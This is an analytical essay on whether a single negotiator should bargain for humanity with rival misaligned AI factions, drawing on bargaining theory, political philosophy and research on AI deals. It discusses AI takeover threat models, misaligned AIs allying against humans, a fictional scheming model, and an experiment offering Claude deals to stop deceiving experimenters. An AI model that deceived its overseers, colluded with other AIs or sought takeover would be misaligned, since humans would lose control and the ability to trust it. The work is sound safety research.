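# A single negotiator for humanity with rival AI systems, and the danger of concentrated power

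## What is a single negotiator for humanity, and why would anyone want one?

A single negotiator for humanity would be an institution with the exclusive right to make agreements with AI systems on behalf of all humans. No such body exists. The case for one starts from a possibility that many researchers on AI risk take seriously, that several advanced AI systems will turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend and would not accept. If those goals also conflict with one another, the result is rival AI factions, each a single system or a group acting together, with goals that differ from those of humans and other AI systems. The outcome to avoid is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. But a faction that is too weak to take over alone, or that expects a rival to get there first, might prefer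 to offer humans something in exchange for their help. Either the person or company it happens to approach would then bargain with it, or one body would do so for everyone.

Almost nobody has written about that choice. The literature on deals between humans and misaligned AIs is small. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the field as a few dozen people who all know each other, and most of their work concerns one AI company bargaining with one of its own models. Only a few paragraphs address who may speak for the rest of humanity. Any answer has to draw on bargaining theory and political history, neither of which was written with anything like this in mind, so it deserves only modest confidence.

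### Why an AI faction might want human help

Without rivalry among the AIs, there may be little to trade. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, first considers a negotiation between all humans and all AIs in which each side values every extra unit of resources as much as the last. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so no deal can help both unless it averts a disaster that would destroy them both. He then considers a slightly more hopeful case, in which the AIs are still united and value resources the same way, but humans care less about each extra unit once they have plenty. Humans could then give a lot away, but it would be hard to get the AIs to believe so large an offer. If humans sincerely offered the AIs half of all future resources, there might be a 50% chance that humans would follow through, and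 the AIs might halve the offer's value again because they cannot easily check what humans tell them. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of future resources to the AIs, enough to discourage a takeover attempt with perhaps a 10% chance of success, but not one that is more likely to succeed.

Suppose instead that there are twenty separate AI systems, each of which values only its own power. For illustration, say a joint takeover would succeed half the time and leave one of the twenty, chosen at random, in charge. Each system can then expect 2.5% of the future from joining in. If humans offer 10% to a system that exposes the others, and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will keep their word, it can expect 5% from accepting. Any one of the twenty therefore does better by exposing the other nineteen, and the humans need only one to accept.

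The rival can also be a system that does not exist yet. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes two fictional models. The earlier one is misaligned but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it knows that a more capable successor will soon replace it. It could hope that the successor happens to share its goals or will later reward it for having helped. It could also try to shape the successor's training in secret, but that would be hard, since its own makers failed at the same task while working openly. Humans, by contrast, already exist and can negotiate now. In the story, nobody makes an offer, and the later model takes over.

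The most obvious thing humans could offer an AI is computing power, which it can use to run copies of itself or to work out what it values. Redwood Research suggests paying through a foundation, whose trustees would hold a donation earmarked for a particular AI and release most of it only after humans could check that the AI had kept its word. Humans could also offer legal rights. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that AIs should be able to own property and enter contracts, because an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. Humans could also supply evidence against a rival AI, since they run the data centres, keep the logs and can switch machines off. Writers on dealmaking mostly discuss AIs giving evidence to humans, by confessing or informing on others, but evidence would be valuable in both directions between factions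 that fear each other.

Whether AIs want any of this is uncertain. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood Research, says they don't need inner experiences to bargain, as long as they act as if they could make deals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic ran the most direct test so far. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose, to see whether it would then stop deceiving the experimenters. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish. So an offer can change a model's behaviour, but this model was nowhere near being able to seize power, and I would not conclude much from the test about a faction that could.

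A harder objection is that rival AIs would side with each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares humans to children who nominally govern a city of feuding sociopaths and pay informers from a chest of treasure. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes how such an alliance could form between AGIs (AIs with general abilities at or above the human level). Its example is a tribe that tries to play two colonising powers off against each other. The colonisers hate one another, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so each learns of the tribe's scheming and can make the other a better counter-offer. This objection gets stronger as AIs pull further ahead of humans. It may well be decisive against vastly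 superhuman systems, but it is less certain before that point. The alliance also depends partly on how poorly the weaker parties communicate among themselves. A common negotiator could improve that, although it could do little about how fast AIs talk to each other.

### The authority problem

Even if a faction wants to deal, the people it can reach may have no right to promise what it wants. Pan makes this point in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which Redwood Research published in April 2026. Future humanity cannot make an agreement today, even if it would benefit from giving an AI slightly more than its chance of taking over is worth. People alive today have no authority over resources in the far future, many of them may underestimate the risk, and they may be too poorly coordinated to make the trade even if they were willing. A research group is in an even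 weaker position, because it cannot commit a government and the company that built the model can train it to refuse outsiders' offers.

Pan concludes that a more powerful "unified human counterparty delegation" would widen the range of possible deals. Governments might have to take part, because only they could make broad and lasting human compliance likely, but Pan thinks involving them looks intractable for now.

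A little arithmetic shows why authority matters so much. Let *a* be the lowest price the AI would accept and *b* the highest price humans would pay if each side fully trusted the other. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that humans will pay, and *q* the humans' estimate of the chance that the AI will deliver. If both sides simply go by expected value, the AI needs an offer of at least *a/p* and the humans will go no higher than *qb*, so a deal is possible only if

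$$pq \ge \frac{a}{b}.$$

In Pan's example, the AI would accept $90 and the humans would pay $100 if each fully trusted the other. If each instead sees only a 50% chance that the other will keep its word, the AI asks for $180 and the humans offer at most $50. Had the AI's price been $10, any payment between $20 and $50 would still work. A negotiator's authority mainly affects *p*, the AI's confidence that the humans will keep their word. Suppose the AI's price is $40 and the humans will still offer at most $50. A company that the AI trusts at 50% can't make a deal, because the AI would ask for $80, but a body that it trusts at 80% can make one at exactly $50.

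Nine months earlier, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and concentrated power, had taken a more relaxed view in the comments under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had written a critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AIs end up killing humanity. In the comments, Finnveden suggested that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would team up with humans instead, since a single defector could inform on all the rest. Davidson argued that humans also have courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting a takeover are breaking the law together and have less reason to believe each other's promises. Nor would all of humanity have to agree to the payment, Davidson argued, since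 "just a few people" would be enough.

Finnveden answered that it depends on what the AI is offered. A few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that other humans were unlikely to reverse, or any lasting means of penalizing humans who cheated it. Those would require some government's support. But Finnveden acknowledged that if the AI values additional resources much less once it has some, it might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet or something". Davidson had already conceded that a large fraction of the stars would be much harder to offer credibly. The two therefore disagree less than it first seems. A handful of people can get help from an AI that is satisfied with little, but their lack of authority becomes a problem when they have to offer a lot or something lasting.

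The reasons so far don't show that the human side needs a monopoly, because a coalition of governments could keep a large promise while companies went on making small ones. The argument for exclusivity comes from side deals, which are agreements that some humans make with an AI faction without going through the single negotiator. If a few people can make a credible offer, they can also undercut everyone else, and a faction can choose whoever asks the least in return. Pan worries about this too, and mentions company insiders or political leaders who might compete for an AI's help to grab power. Bargaining jointly might also get humans better terms.

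### Four strengths of joint action

Institutions could stop people from being exploited one at a time with much less power than a monopoly would have. For example, a faction might offer one AI company proof that a rival faction has sabotaged the company's servers, in exchange for a large block of computing power.

Under *a rule that nobody answers alone*, the company may listen, but it must tell the others and consult them before it replies, much as astronomers' protocols ask of anyone who detects an extraterrestrial signal. It can then say what it likes. *A coordinated mandate* goes further. The company still does its own bargaining, but every company and government works from the same instructions and limits, set in advance. These might cap the computing power they can offer and rule out any rights that later generations could not take back.

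With *an exclusive negotiator*, the company has to hand the offer over. Only one body can make a binding agreement, perhaps subject to ratification (approval by a separate body before the agreement takes effect). A side deal has no legal force, but the company isn't penalized for trying to make one. The lack of legal force may not deter side deals much, because an AI that has already received its computing power doesn't need a court to enforce the bargain. The strongest version is therefore *an exclusive negotiator that also punishes side deals*. It has to find those deals before it can punish them, so it needs some way of watching the people and machines that might be making them.

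### Hobbes, Locke and the price of a common power

Political philosophers have argued over a similar bargain for centuries. Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile from the English Civil War, argued that without a common power, people have no assurance that others will keep their agreements, so even those who would prefer peace have reason to strike first. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. His remedy was for everyone to authorise one sovereign, a man or an assembly, to act in their name. He thought a multitude could become a single person only through such a representative. This is close to the case for the strongest kind of negotiator. A company that turns down a faction's offer has no guarantee that its competitors will do the same, and a promise among them to refuse side deals is worth little if nobody enforces it. Hobbes knew that sovereigns could behave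 badly, but he thought even the worst of them did little harm compared with civil war.

John Locke thought this a poor trade. In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), where his named opponent was the royalist Robert Filmer rather than Hobbes, he mocked the idea that people would leave the state of nature only to put themselves under an absolute ruler. They would be taking care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, yet be "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He also argued that, whatever the ruler's character, one man who commands a hundred thousand is more dangerous than a hundred thousand men acting singly.

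A negotiator with the power to punish side deals could itself become a danger to the people it was meant to protect, in two ways. Its officers could use its monitoring and its access to powerful AIs for an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group illegitimately seizes power with the help of advanced AI. Or the negotiator could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve an outside party or its own officers instead of the people it represents. An AI faction would need to win over only a few people instead of thousands of separate ones. This would make the negotiator a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail.

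Locke's comparison fits the AI case imperfectly, because polecats and foxes stay small and an AI faction capable of takeover would not. People who refuse a common power for fear of its officers may still face a lion in the form of such a faction. Weak institutions can also fail by doing nothing. Kokotajlo favours international coordination on AI development and accepts that this amounts to "one hegemon", but only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the vetoes of the Council's five permanent members would block a binding treaty.

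Locke also wanted people to leave the state of nature and live under a government with standing laws and a legislature they could replace if it betrayed their trust. A Lockean could accept a joint negotiator, even an exclusive one, if the people it spoke for could still refuse its agreements and dismiss it. It is much less certain that they could do so once the negotiator could detect and punish every side deal.

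## Does bargaining as one get humans a better deal?

Uniting can get humans a much better deal, but in some situations it gets them a worse one. The result depends mainly on whether an AI faction needs one group of humans or all of them. Economists developed most of the relevant theory for unions, firms and governments, so applying it to AI factions extends it to a new case.

The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Two bargainers with something to gain from a deal will, on this rule, choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side has if they reach no agreement. If a deal gives an AI $u_A$ and humans $u_H$, and they would have $d_A$ and $d_H$ without one, the rule picks the deal that makes

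$$(u_A-d_A)(u_H-d_H)$$

as large as possible. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, for instance that the bargainers waste nothing and that two bargainers in identical positions get identical amounts. It is a benchmark for well-informed bargainers and often a poor description of how people haggle. When there is one unit to share and each side values every part of it equally, the humans get

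$$u_H = d_H + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-d_A-d_H).$$

Each side keeps its fallback and they halve the rest. If both would otherwise have nothing, each gets 1/2.

### When the AI needs one group, and when it needs both

Suppose an AI faction wants a block of computing power, and two human-run companies each have enough of it. A deal with either company creates a surplus of 1 after the cost of supplying the computing power. If one company asks for 0.3 of the surplus, the other can offer to accept 0.2, and the undercutting continues until the companies get none of it. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's rule to such cases by treating what a smaller coalition could get on its own as a constraint on the final deal. The faction and either company could create the whole surplus without the other company, so each of those pairs must get at least 1. That leaves nothing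 for the company outside each pair, so both companies get 0. If the companies merge, the faction has no other supplier, and Nash's rule gives the humans 1/2.

That is the strongest case for a single negotiator, but it weakens quickly if the companies are imperfect substitutes. If the AI could get only 0.8 of the value by going to the second company, it would refuse anything below 0.8 from the first. That would leave the humans 0.2, so merging would gain them 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the second company could supply only 0.4 of the value, merging would gain the humans nothing, because the AI already gets 0.5 by staying and can't credibly threaten to leave.

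Now suppose the faction wants a legal right to keep running, and needs it from two governments because either could shut it down. Each of the three bargainers can veto the deal. Maximising the product of their gains gives each 1/3 of the total gain, so the humans get 2/3 between them. If the two governments merge into one negotiator, the humans get only 1/2. If the faction needs the right from $n$ governments, the humans get $n/(n+1)$ by bargaining separately and still only 1/2 by bargaining together.

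The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this result in 1977, and it is now called the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox. Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but that it can when some smaller set of bargainers could make a deal without the rest. The two companies with computing power could make such a deal. Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that a merger reduces several "rights to talk" to one, which helps whoever stays outside it.

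The paradox depends on the three-way talks succeeding, which Nash's rule assumes. A single negotiator might be worth having because it fails less often. If talks with a single negotiator always succeeded, two governments would do better to bargain as one whenever their separate talks had more than a 25% chance of failing. With ten governments, the humans' combined share from separate bargaining is 10/11, so the threshold rises to 45%, but talks that any of ten governments can veto are also much more likely to fail.

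In some later models the paradox disappears. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) models players who take turns proposing a division, with a merged group proposing in proportion to its size. In one example with three players, two of them would get 109/96 each by bargaining alone. If they merge and count as one voice, each gets 108/96, but if both keep their chance to propose, each gets 112/96. The published version (2012) shows that the paradox disappears in every game where a player adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. Under the proportional rule, the two merged governments would keep their 2/3. However, an AI faction seems to have little reason to agree to that rule, since it would do better if the merged body counted as one party.

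Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* describes a different approach, which humans could use without the other side's permission. In Imai's example, one player values every unit of money equally. The other two value each extra unit less than the last, with utility equal to the square root of what they receive. Bargaining separately, the three get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If a single representative with the same square-root preferences speaks for the second and third players, their total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But if they first sign a binding contract that pays one of them in proportion to the square of whatever the pair wins, their total rises to 2/3. The squaring cancels the square root, so that member now values every extra unit the pair wins equally, as the first player does.

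Imai's preferences resemble those in Finnveden's more hopeful scenario, where humans, unlike the AIs, value each extra unit less than the last. That makes a deal easier to find, but it also makes humans weaker bargainers under Nash's rule. A single negotiator with those square-root preferences would get 1/3 of the surplus rather than 1/2. Humans might therefore want to give their negotiator stricter instructions than their own preferences suggest.

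### Which humans can replace one another?

Research on trade unions supports the distinction between a better deal for one group and a better deal for both. In Horn and Wolinsky's 1988 model, a firm employs two kinds of workers, who can form one union or two. A joint union gets better wages when the firm can replace one kind of worker with the other, and worse wages when it needs both. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, review this literature and reach a more pessimistic result. They let the union and the firm bargain over jobs as well as wages, and find that a merger always leaves at least one group of workers worse off than it would be alone. In the extreme case, one group gets only the competitive wage while the other gets a large premium. But they also assume that the firm needs some minimum amount of each kind of labour, which gives each group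 something close to a veto and may partly explain why their result is more pessimistic.

Their examples of unions breaking up fit the paradox too. Germany's airline pilots, hospital doctors and train drivers all left larger bargaining groups to negotiate for themselves, and the train drivers fought Deutsche Bahn for almost a year to get their own agreement. A railway can't run without drivers, but workers who are easy to replace would have much less to gain from leaving.

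Whether humans get a better deal from an AI faction by bargaining as one probably depends on what the faction wants. Several companies can supply computing power, and a faction may need only one willing person to keep a secret or pass on a rival's plans. In these deals, separate humans undercut each other. But a promise not to switch an AI off is worth little unless every government and company able to do so takes part, and joint bargaining could lower the humans' share of such a deal. A single negotiator might still be worthwhile, because an AI would have more reason to believe the negotiator's promise. That would make a deal more likely without necessarily increasing the humans' share.

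The same arithmetic applies to the AIs. If two rival factions both want exclusive help from humans, and one negotiator controls that help, the factions will bid against each other until the humans have almost the whole surplus. If the humans are also in two groups, each faction can pair off with one, and the theory no longer determines a price. If the factions merge, a single human negotiator is back to getting 1/2. Much of what a single negotiator could win therefore depends on the factions staying apart, and as *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued, they may find it easier to reach terms with each other than with humans.

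### Fighting as one

Bargaining theory leaves out the chance that a divided side loses outright. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models that risk in a political fight between a "pro-human movement", which wants to stop AI from replacing people, and a movement that wants AI deployed without such limits. Its treatment of unity applies fairly easily to bargaining with AI factions, although both movements in the model consist of humans and organisations, not AI factions making offers.

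The pro-human side has *m* parts and its opponent has *n*. The opponent is *s* times as strong in total, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. One part from each side meets in a battle, and the chance of winning is proportional to strength, so the odds against the pro-human side in each battle are $r = sm/n$. The pro-human side wins the whole conflict if it gets *n* battles ahead before it falls *m* battles behind. When $r$ is not 1, its overall chance is

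$$Q = \frac{1-r^m}{1-r^{m+n}},$$

and when $r$ is exactly 1 the chance is $m/(m+n)$.

Dividing a side in this model makes each part weaker, but it also gives the side more parts to lose before it is defeated. Park and Tegmark prove that the weakening matters more against a sufficiently strong opponent, so complete unity gives the best chance of winning. Against an opponent in ten parts with ten times its strength, a united pro-human side wins about 9% of the time, while one in two parts wins less than 0.1% of the time. But if the two sides have equal total strength, the pro-human side wins 90% of the time as one part and 97% as four. As one part, it loses everything if it ever falls a single battle behind. So even in a model that Park and Tegmark use to argue for unity, having a single point of failure lowers the pro-human side's chance of winning when the opponent isn't overwhelmingly strong.

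Park and Tegmark then ask why a side would stay divided when unity would help. Uniting costs each member *k* up front, and any member can veto it. Victory brings each member a benefit *b* in every later period, which it discounts at a rate $\delta$. If unity raises the chance of winning by $\Delta Q$, a member refuses to unite when

$$\frac{b}{k}\cdot\frac{\Delta Q}{e^{\delta}-1} < 1.$$

Five kinds of member are therefore likely to hold out. Myopic members discount the future heavily, naive members underestimate how much they would lose if defeated, and "collaborationists" expect to gain from the other side's victory. Defeatists think the opponent is too strong for unity to help, and complacent members think it is too weak for unity to be necessary. Myopia alone can make a large difference. In the example with the very strong opponent, a member with a discount rate of 0.05 would join once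 the benefit per period reached about 0.6 times the cost of uniting. At a rate of 0.5, the benefit would have to be more than seven times the cost.

The collaborationist is the closest match to someone who makes a side deal, but only a partial one, because Park and Tegmark fix each member's benefit in advance. An AI faction could choose whom to pay and how much, and if it needed only one defector, it could spend its whole budget on that person.

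The historical support is thin. Park and Tegmark describe three military campaigns in which a divided army lost, including Napoleon's 1796–97 defeat of 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops with 38,000 of his own. They also cite corporate campaigns that split environmental movements, and public remarks by AI executives that could encourage the five attitudes. They call this corroboration "preliminary", which is fair. They chose cases where division had failed and did not look for divided sides that won or united sides that lost. The battles also don't test the five explanations, since an army can be divided because of bad generalship rather than its members' myopia or complacency. The proof holds given its assumptions, but these examples give little reason to think the assumptions are right.

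### What happened in the laboratory

*Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (Berninghaus, Güth and Keser, 1999) tests this more directly. In the experiment, 144 students at the University of Karlsruhe played 20 rounds of a game with three roles, X, Y and Z. X and Y could each bargain with Z over 97 units of money. If both voted to merge, they instead bargained with Z as one over 194 units and split their winnings equally. Each bargainer stated a demand and a lower bottom line. If the demands were incompatible, the computer tried the bottom lines, and if those were also incompatible, everyone got a fallback payment. Y's fallback payment was higher than X's.

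With these numbers, Nash's rule gives X 43 units and Y 55 if they bargain separately, and 52 each if they merge. Merging would raise their joint total from 98 to 104, but Y would lose 3 and should therefore vote against it. In fact, 51% of Y's votes and 77% of X's were in favour, and 40% of the bargaining was collective. Merging had no significant effect on what X and Y earned, but it reduced Z's earnings. The paper's later version, *Unity suggests strength* (2003), attributes Z's loss to more frequent breakdowns in bargaining, which happened because the merged players were more ambitious.

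Players in the role of Z set lower bottom lines against the merged pair than against X or Y alone, so they seemed to think that unity made the pair stronger. But the pair did not earn more as a result. If people overestimate how much unity helps them, a negotiator for humanity might make the same mistake, with much worse consequences than the small losses in the experiment.

The experiment doesn't test the best argument for uniting, though, because X and Y could not undercut each other. They had separate sums to bargain over, so Z could never replace one with the other. An experiment in which Z needed only one of them would be much more informative about side deals. *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler, 2002) reports earlier experiments that varied the payoffs so that merging should raise, lower or leave unchanged what the pair could win. Players responded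 to the differences in their positions, but not in the way Nash's rule predicts.

### Why a negotiator may want its hands tied

So far the single negotiator has been free to accept any deal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that such freedom can be a weakness. If a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, the buyer will struggle to hold out for $16,000. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller must take that price or lose the sale. Schelling saw the same advantage for an American president whose position Congress has fixed by law, because foreign governments would expect concessions from a president who was free to make them.

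A mandate that caps the computing power on offer could help a negotiator credibly refuse AI factions' demands for more. Facing several factions at once could also help. Schelling noted that a bargainer with many other negotiations can credibly refuse a concession, because granting it would lead everyone else to ask for the same. A company that expects to deal with only one AI, and only once, can't give that reason for refusing.

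Schelling was clear that tying a negotiator's hands has drawbacks. The other side must be able to see the limit, which is awkward if secrecy is necessary for other reasons. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, there is no deal. The other side may also find whoever can release the commitment and pay them to do it, which would be a serious risk if an AI faction could reach the people who set the mandate.

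The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gave the idea a more political form, in which a negotiator plays a "two-level game", bargaining with foreigners at one table and with people at home at another. The agreements that people at home would ratify make up the negotiator's "win-set". A small win-set can strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position because it rules out many concessions, but it also makes it less likely that any deal is acceptable to both sides. Putnam's example is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, in which one country or the other rejected several tentative agreements before the war. A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, where a negotiator makes a sincere promise and then fails to get it approved. An AI that foresees this risk will ask for more or refuse to deal, though it could avoid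 part of the problem by waiting for ratification before it delivers anything.

Formal models give mixed results on whether ratification helps. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that a small win-set can exclude good deals as well as bad ones. Many earlier models assume that ratifiers treat every offer as final. Humphreys lets them reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one, and finds that ratifiers then help their negotiator in most cases where failing to agree would leave everyone worse off. The exceptions arise when negotiators are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide. An urgent decision about whether to switch on a particular AI might have both features.

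Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, find that when two groups must each ratify a deal, a group that requires a larger majority gets a larger total and divides it more equally among its members. This is again because outsiders can play members against each other, which a larger majority makes harder. In the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, Sethi imagines Canada negotiating a treaty with the United States. If a simple majority of the Senate were enough, Canada could propose a treaty that suits 26 of the 50 states and ignores the rest. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have to satisfy 34. An AI faction facing an assembly of governments would have the same incentive to offer terms that suit only the majority that is easiest to satisfy.

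Sethi and Yoo's result on delegation is less encouraging for a single negotiator. When only some members of a group can shape the proposals, the group gets less in total and shares it less equally. Members outside the committee know they will never write a deal in their own favour, so they will vote for a poor one. A larger committee reduces the inequality. Sethi's example is the 1944 water treaty with Mexico, which gave Texas more water from the Rio Grande at the expense of states that used the Colorado River, especially California. A Texan chaired the Senate committee that handled much of the negotiation. The treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could exploit this, but it still left clear winners and losers.

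If this carries over, an exclusive negotiator run by a few powerful governments could get humanity a worse deal than a body in which every group can shape proposals. This could happen without anyone taking a bribe, because the excluded groups would have lowered their expectations. The finding comes from a stylised model about dividing a fixed amount, and such models can be sensitive to details. Sethi and Yoo found in an earlier version that smaller groups extract more, which would favour dictatorships, but in the published version they found that a group's size makes no difference. Their explanation of why delegation weakens a group is at least easy to follow, and a negotiator's designers would have to answer it.

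### When the AI could use force

A powerful AI faction that gets no deal could try to take what it wants, rather than accept the modest fallback assumed so far. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this possibility. Suppose an AI has a chance *w* of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share *c* of what the two sides are fighting over. The AI can then expect $w(1-c)$ from fighting, and humans can expect $(1-w)(1-c)$. Both would prefer some peaceful division to war, because peace saves the share that war would destroy.

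Goldstein's model doesn't say how the two sides would divide that saving. Putting the expected results of war into Nash's rule as the disagreement point gives humans

$$u_H = (1-w)(1-c)+\frac{c}{2}.$$

If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20%, humans get 0.5. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, humans get 0.18. If its chance is 99% and war destroys only 2%, humans get about 0.02.

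Uniting can add at most $c/2$ through better bargaining, which is the humans' half of the saving. Suppose an AI with a 90% chance of winning could otherwise play human groups against each other and keep the whole saving. Uniting would then more than double the humans' share, from 0.08 to 0.18. But if the AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, there would be hardly any saving to divide, and a negotiator could gain almost nothing. Goldstein makes the same point about AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. People who step on ant-hills do not negotiate with the ants, because they lose nothing by fighting them.

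Unity could also improve humans' fallback if bargaining fails. In Park and Tegmark's model, if defending themselves together helped humans cut the AI's chance of winning from 90% to 80%, their share would rise further, from 0.18 to 0.26. That gain would come from sharing warnings and protecting the same data centres, which might not require a monopoly on making deals.

Giving a negotiator a mandate that can't be changed is more dangerous when the two sides could go to war. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and many people may assume that AIs could never fight. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what the sides are dividing, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 90% while humans put it at 50%. The AI will want at least 72% of the original total and the humans at least 40%, which adds up to 112%, so no peaceful division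 satisfies both. If the humans are wrong, a flexible negotiator can learn this and lower its demands, but one whose mandate nobody can change in time will keep refusing until the talks collapse.

Greater intelligence alone would not defeat a well-made commitment, because Schelling's buyer wins even against a cleverer seller. But an AI might be better at making commitments. In Schelling's simplest case, where both sides can bind themselves absolutely, the first to do so wins. An AI faction could commit itself in seconds, before a human assembly had met. This gives humans a reason to agree on a mandate before any offer arrives, but an AI could still ignore the mandate if it no longer needed anything from them.

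Goldstein argues that if an AI expects to be much stronger next year, humans would have little reason to believe its promise to respect a settlement. The settlement could itself shift the balance of power if it covered the AI's right to improve itself or humans' ability to switch it off. Neither uniting nor better bargaining tactics would make the AI's promises more trustworthy. Uniting would help most while AI factions still need computing power, evidence or permission that humans control, and humans would be wise to insist on getting their side of any bargain before that changes.

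## What powers would the negotiator need, and could its leaders turn them on everyone else?

An exclusive negotiator that could stop side deals would need at least six powers. It would have to control contact with AI factions, detect side deals, punish the people who make them, control whatever it promises to give, keep some of its business secret, and bind later governments to its promises. Each power would make it a stronger bargainer, but its officers could also use each one against the people they represent.

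Nobody seems to have drafted a charter for such a body. The nearest thing is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it could be done safely. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and appoint a Director-General to run a technical body. The draft has no provision for bargaining with AIs, but the MIRI team had to work out how to stop people from secretly misusing AI chips, and a negotiator looking for side deals would face much the same problem.

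### Contact and secrecy

Giving the negotiator exclusive contact with the faction's AI would stop companies from undercutting one another, but it would be hard to arrange if that AI runs inside products people use every day, because a ban on talking to it would amount to a ban on using it. Banning only agreements with the AI would be narrower, but officials would then have to decide when a conversation had become an agreement.

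The officials who control contact would also control what everyone else hears. Suppose a chief negotiator announced that a faction would attack unless humans accepted much wider surveillance. If nobody else could speak to the faction, nobody could check whether it had made the threat. The same official could hide an offer that would have suited the public. Letting several independent bodies listen to the talks would make such deception much harder, and the negotiator could still be the only one allowed to make agreements.

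The negotiator would still need some secrecy. A mandate gives it the advantage Schelling described only if the other side can see the mandate's limits, but it would want to hide how far below those limits it hoped to settle. An AI that informs on its allies would also need protection from them, as a human informant would. But the people who ratify an agreement can't judge what is hidden from them, and officers could also use the secrecy to hide a deal they had made for themselves.

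Scher and colleagues face this problem too. They suggest that their technical body could borrow practices from intelligence agencies, including a rule that an agency needs a partner's permission to pass on what that partner has shared, potentially even to oversight bodies. But they would also give whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum and protection from contracts that forbid them from speaking. These protections are mostly for people who report governments and companies that break the ban. A negotiator's staff would need the same protections to report the negotiator, and someone other than the negotiator to report to.

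### Finding side deals

Computing power is the easiest payment to trace, because AI chips are expensive and advanced AI needs thousands of them. Under the draft agreement, governments would have 120 days to move every large cluster into declared facilities, where "large" means more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their registers of clusters at least every 90 days and would need the technical body's approval before moving AI chips. If the council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, although each would keep using its intelligence services to watch the other.

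People are harder to track than chips. The agreement would enforce its restrictions on research by allowing officials to interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this could work because relatively few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that probably only hundreds of them are critical.

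People without that kind of skill could still make side deals. Anyone with enough money could offer the "big bitcoin wallet" that Finnveden thought might satisfy an AI, and a night-shift technician might be able to copy a rival faction's logs. To catch most side deals, a negotiator would have to watch far more people than MIRI's inspectors would interview, and probably read their messages to AI systems. Scher and colleagues call monitoring consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable". The negotiator could instead watch only large clusters and AI company staff, and accept that it would miss many smaller deals. That seems better unless small deals could do enormous damage, which is possible if one stolen secret is enough to help a faction take over.

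Once such a system exists, officials can use it for other purposes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced how governments and companies developed and used six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, the study found features that made abuse easier, such as human checks that users ignored and central stores of administrative data that officials could use for political punishment. Executives, particularly in security and military institutions, often directed centralised systems without formal oversight.

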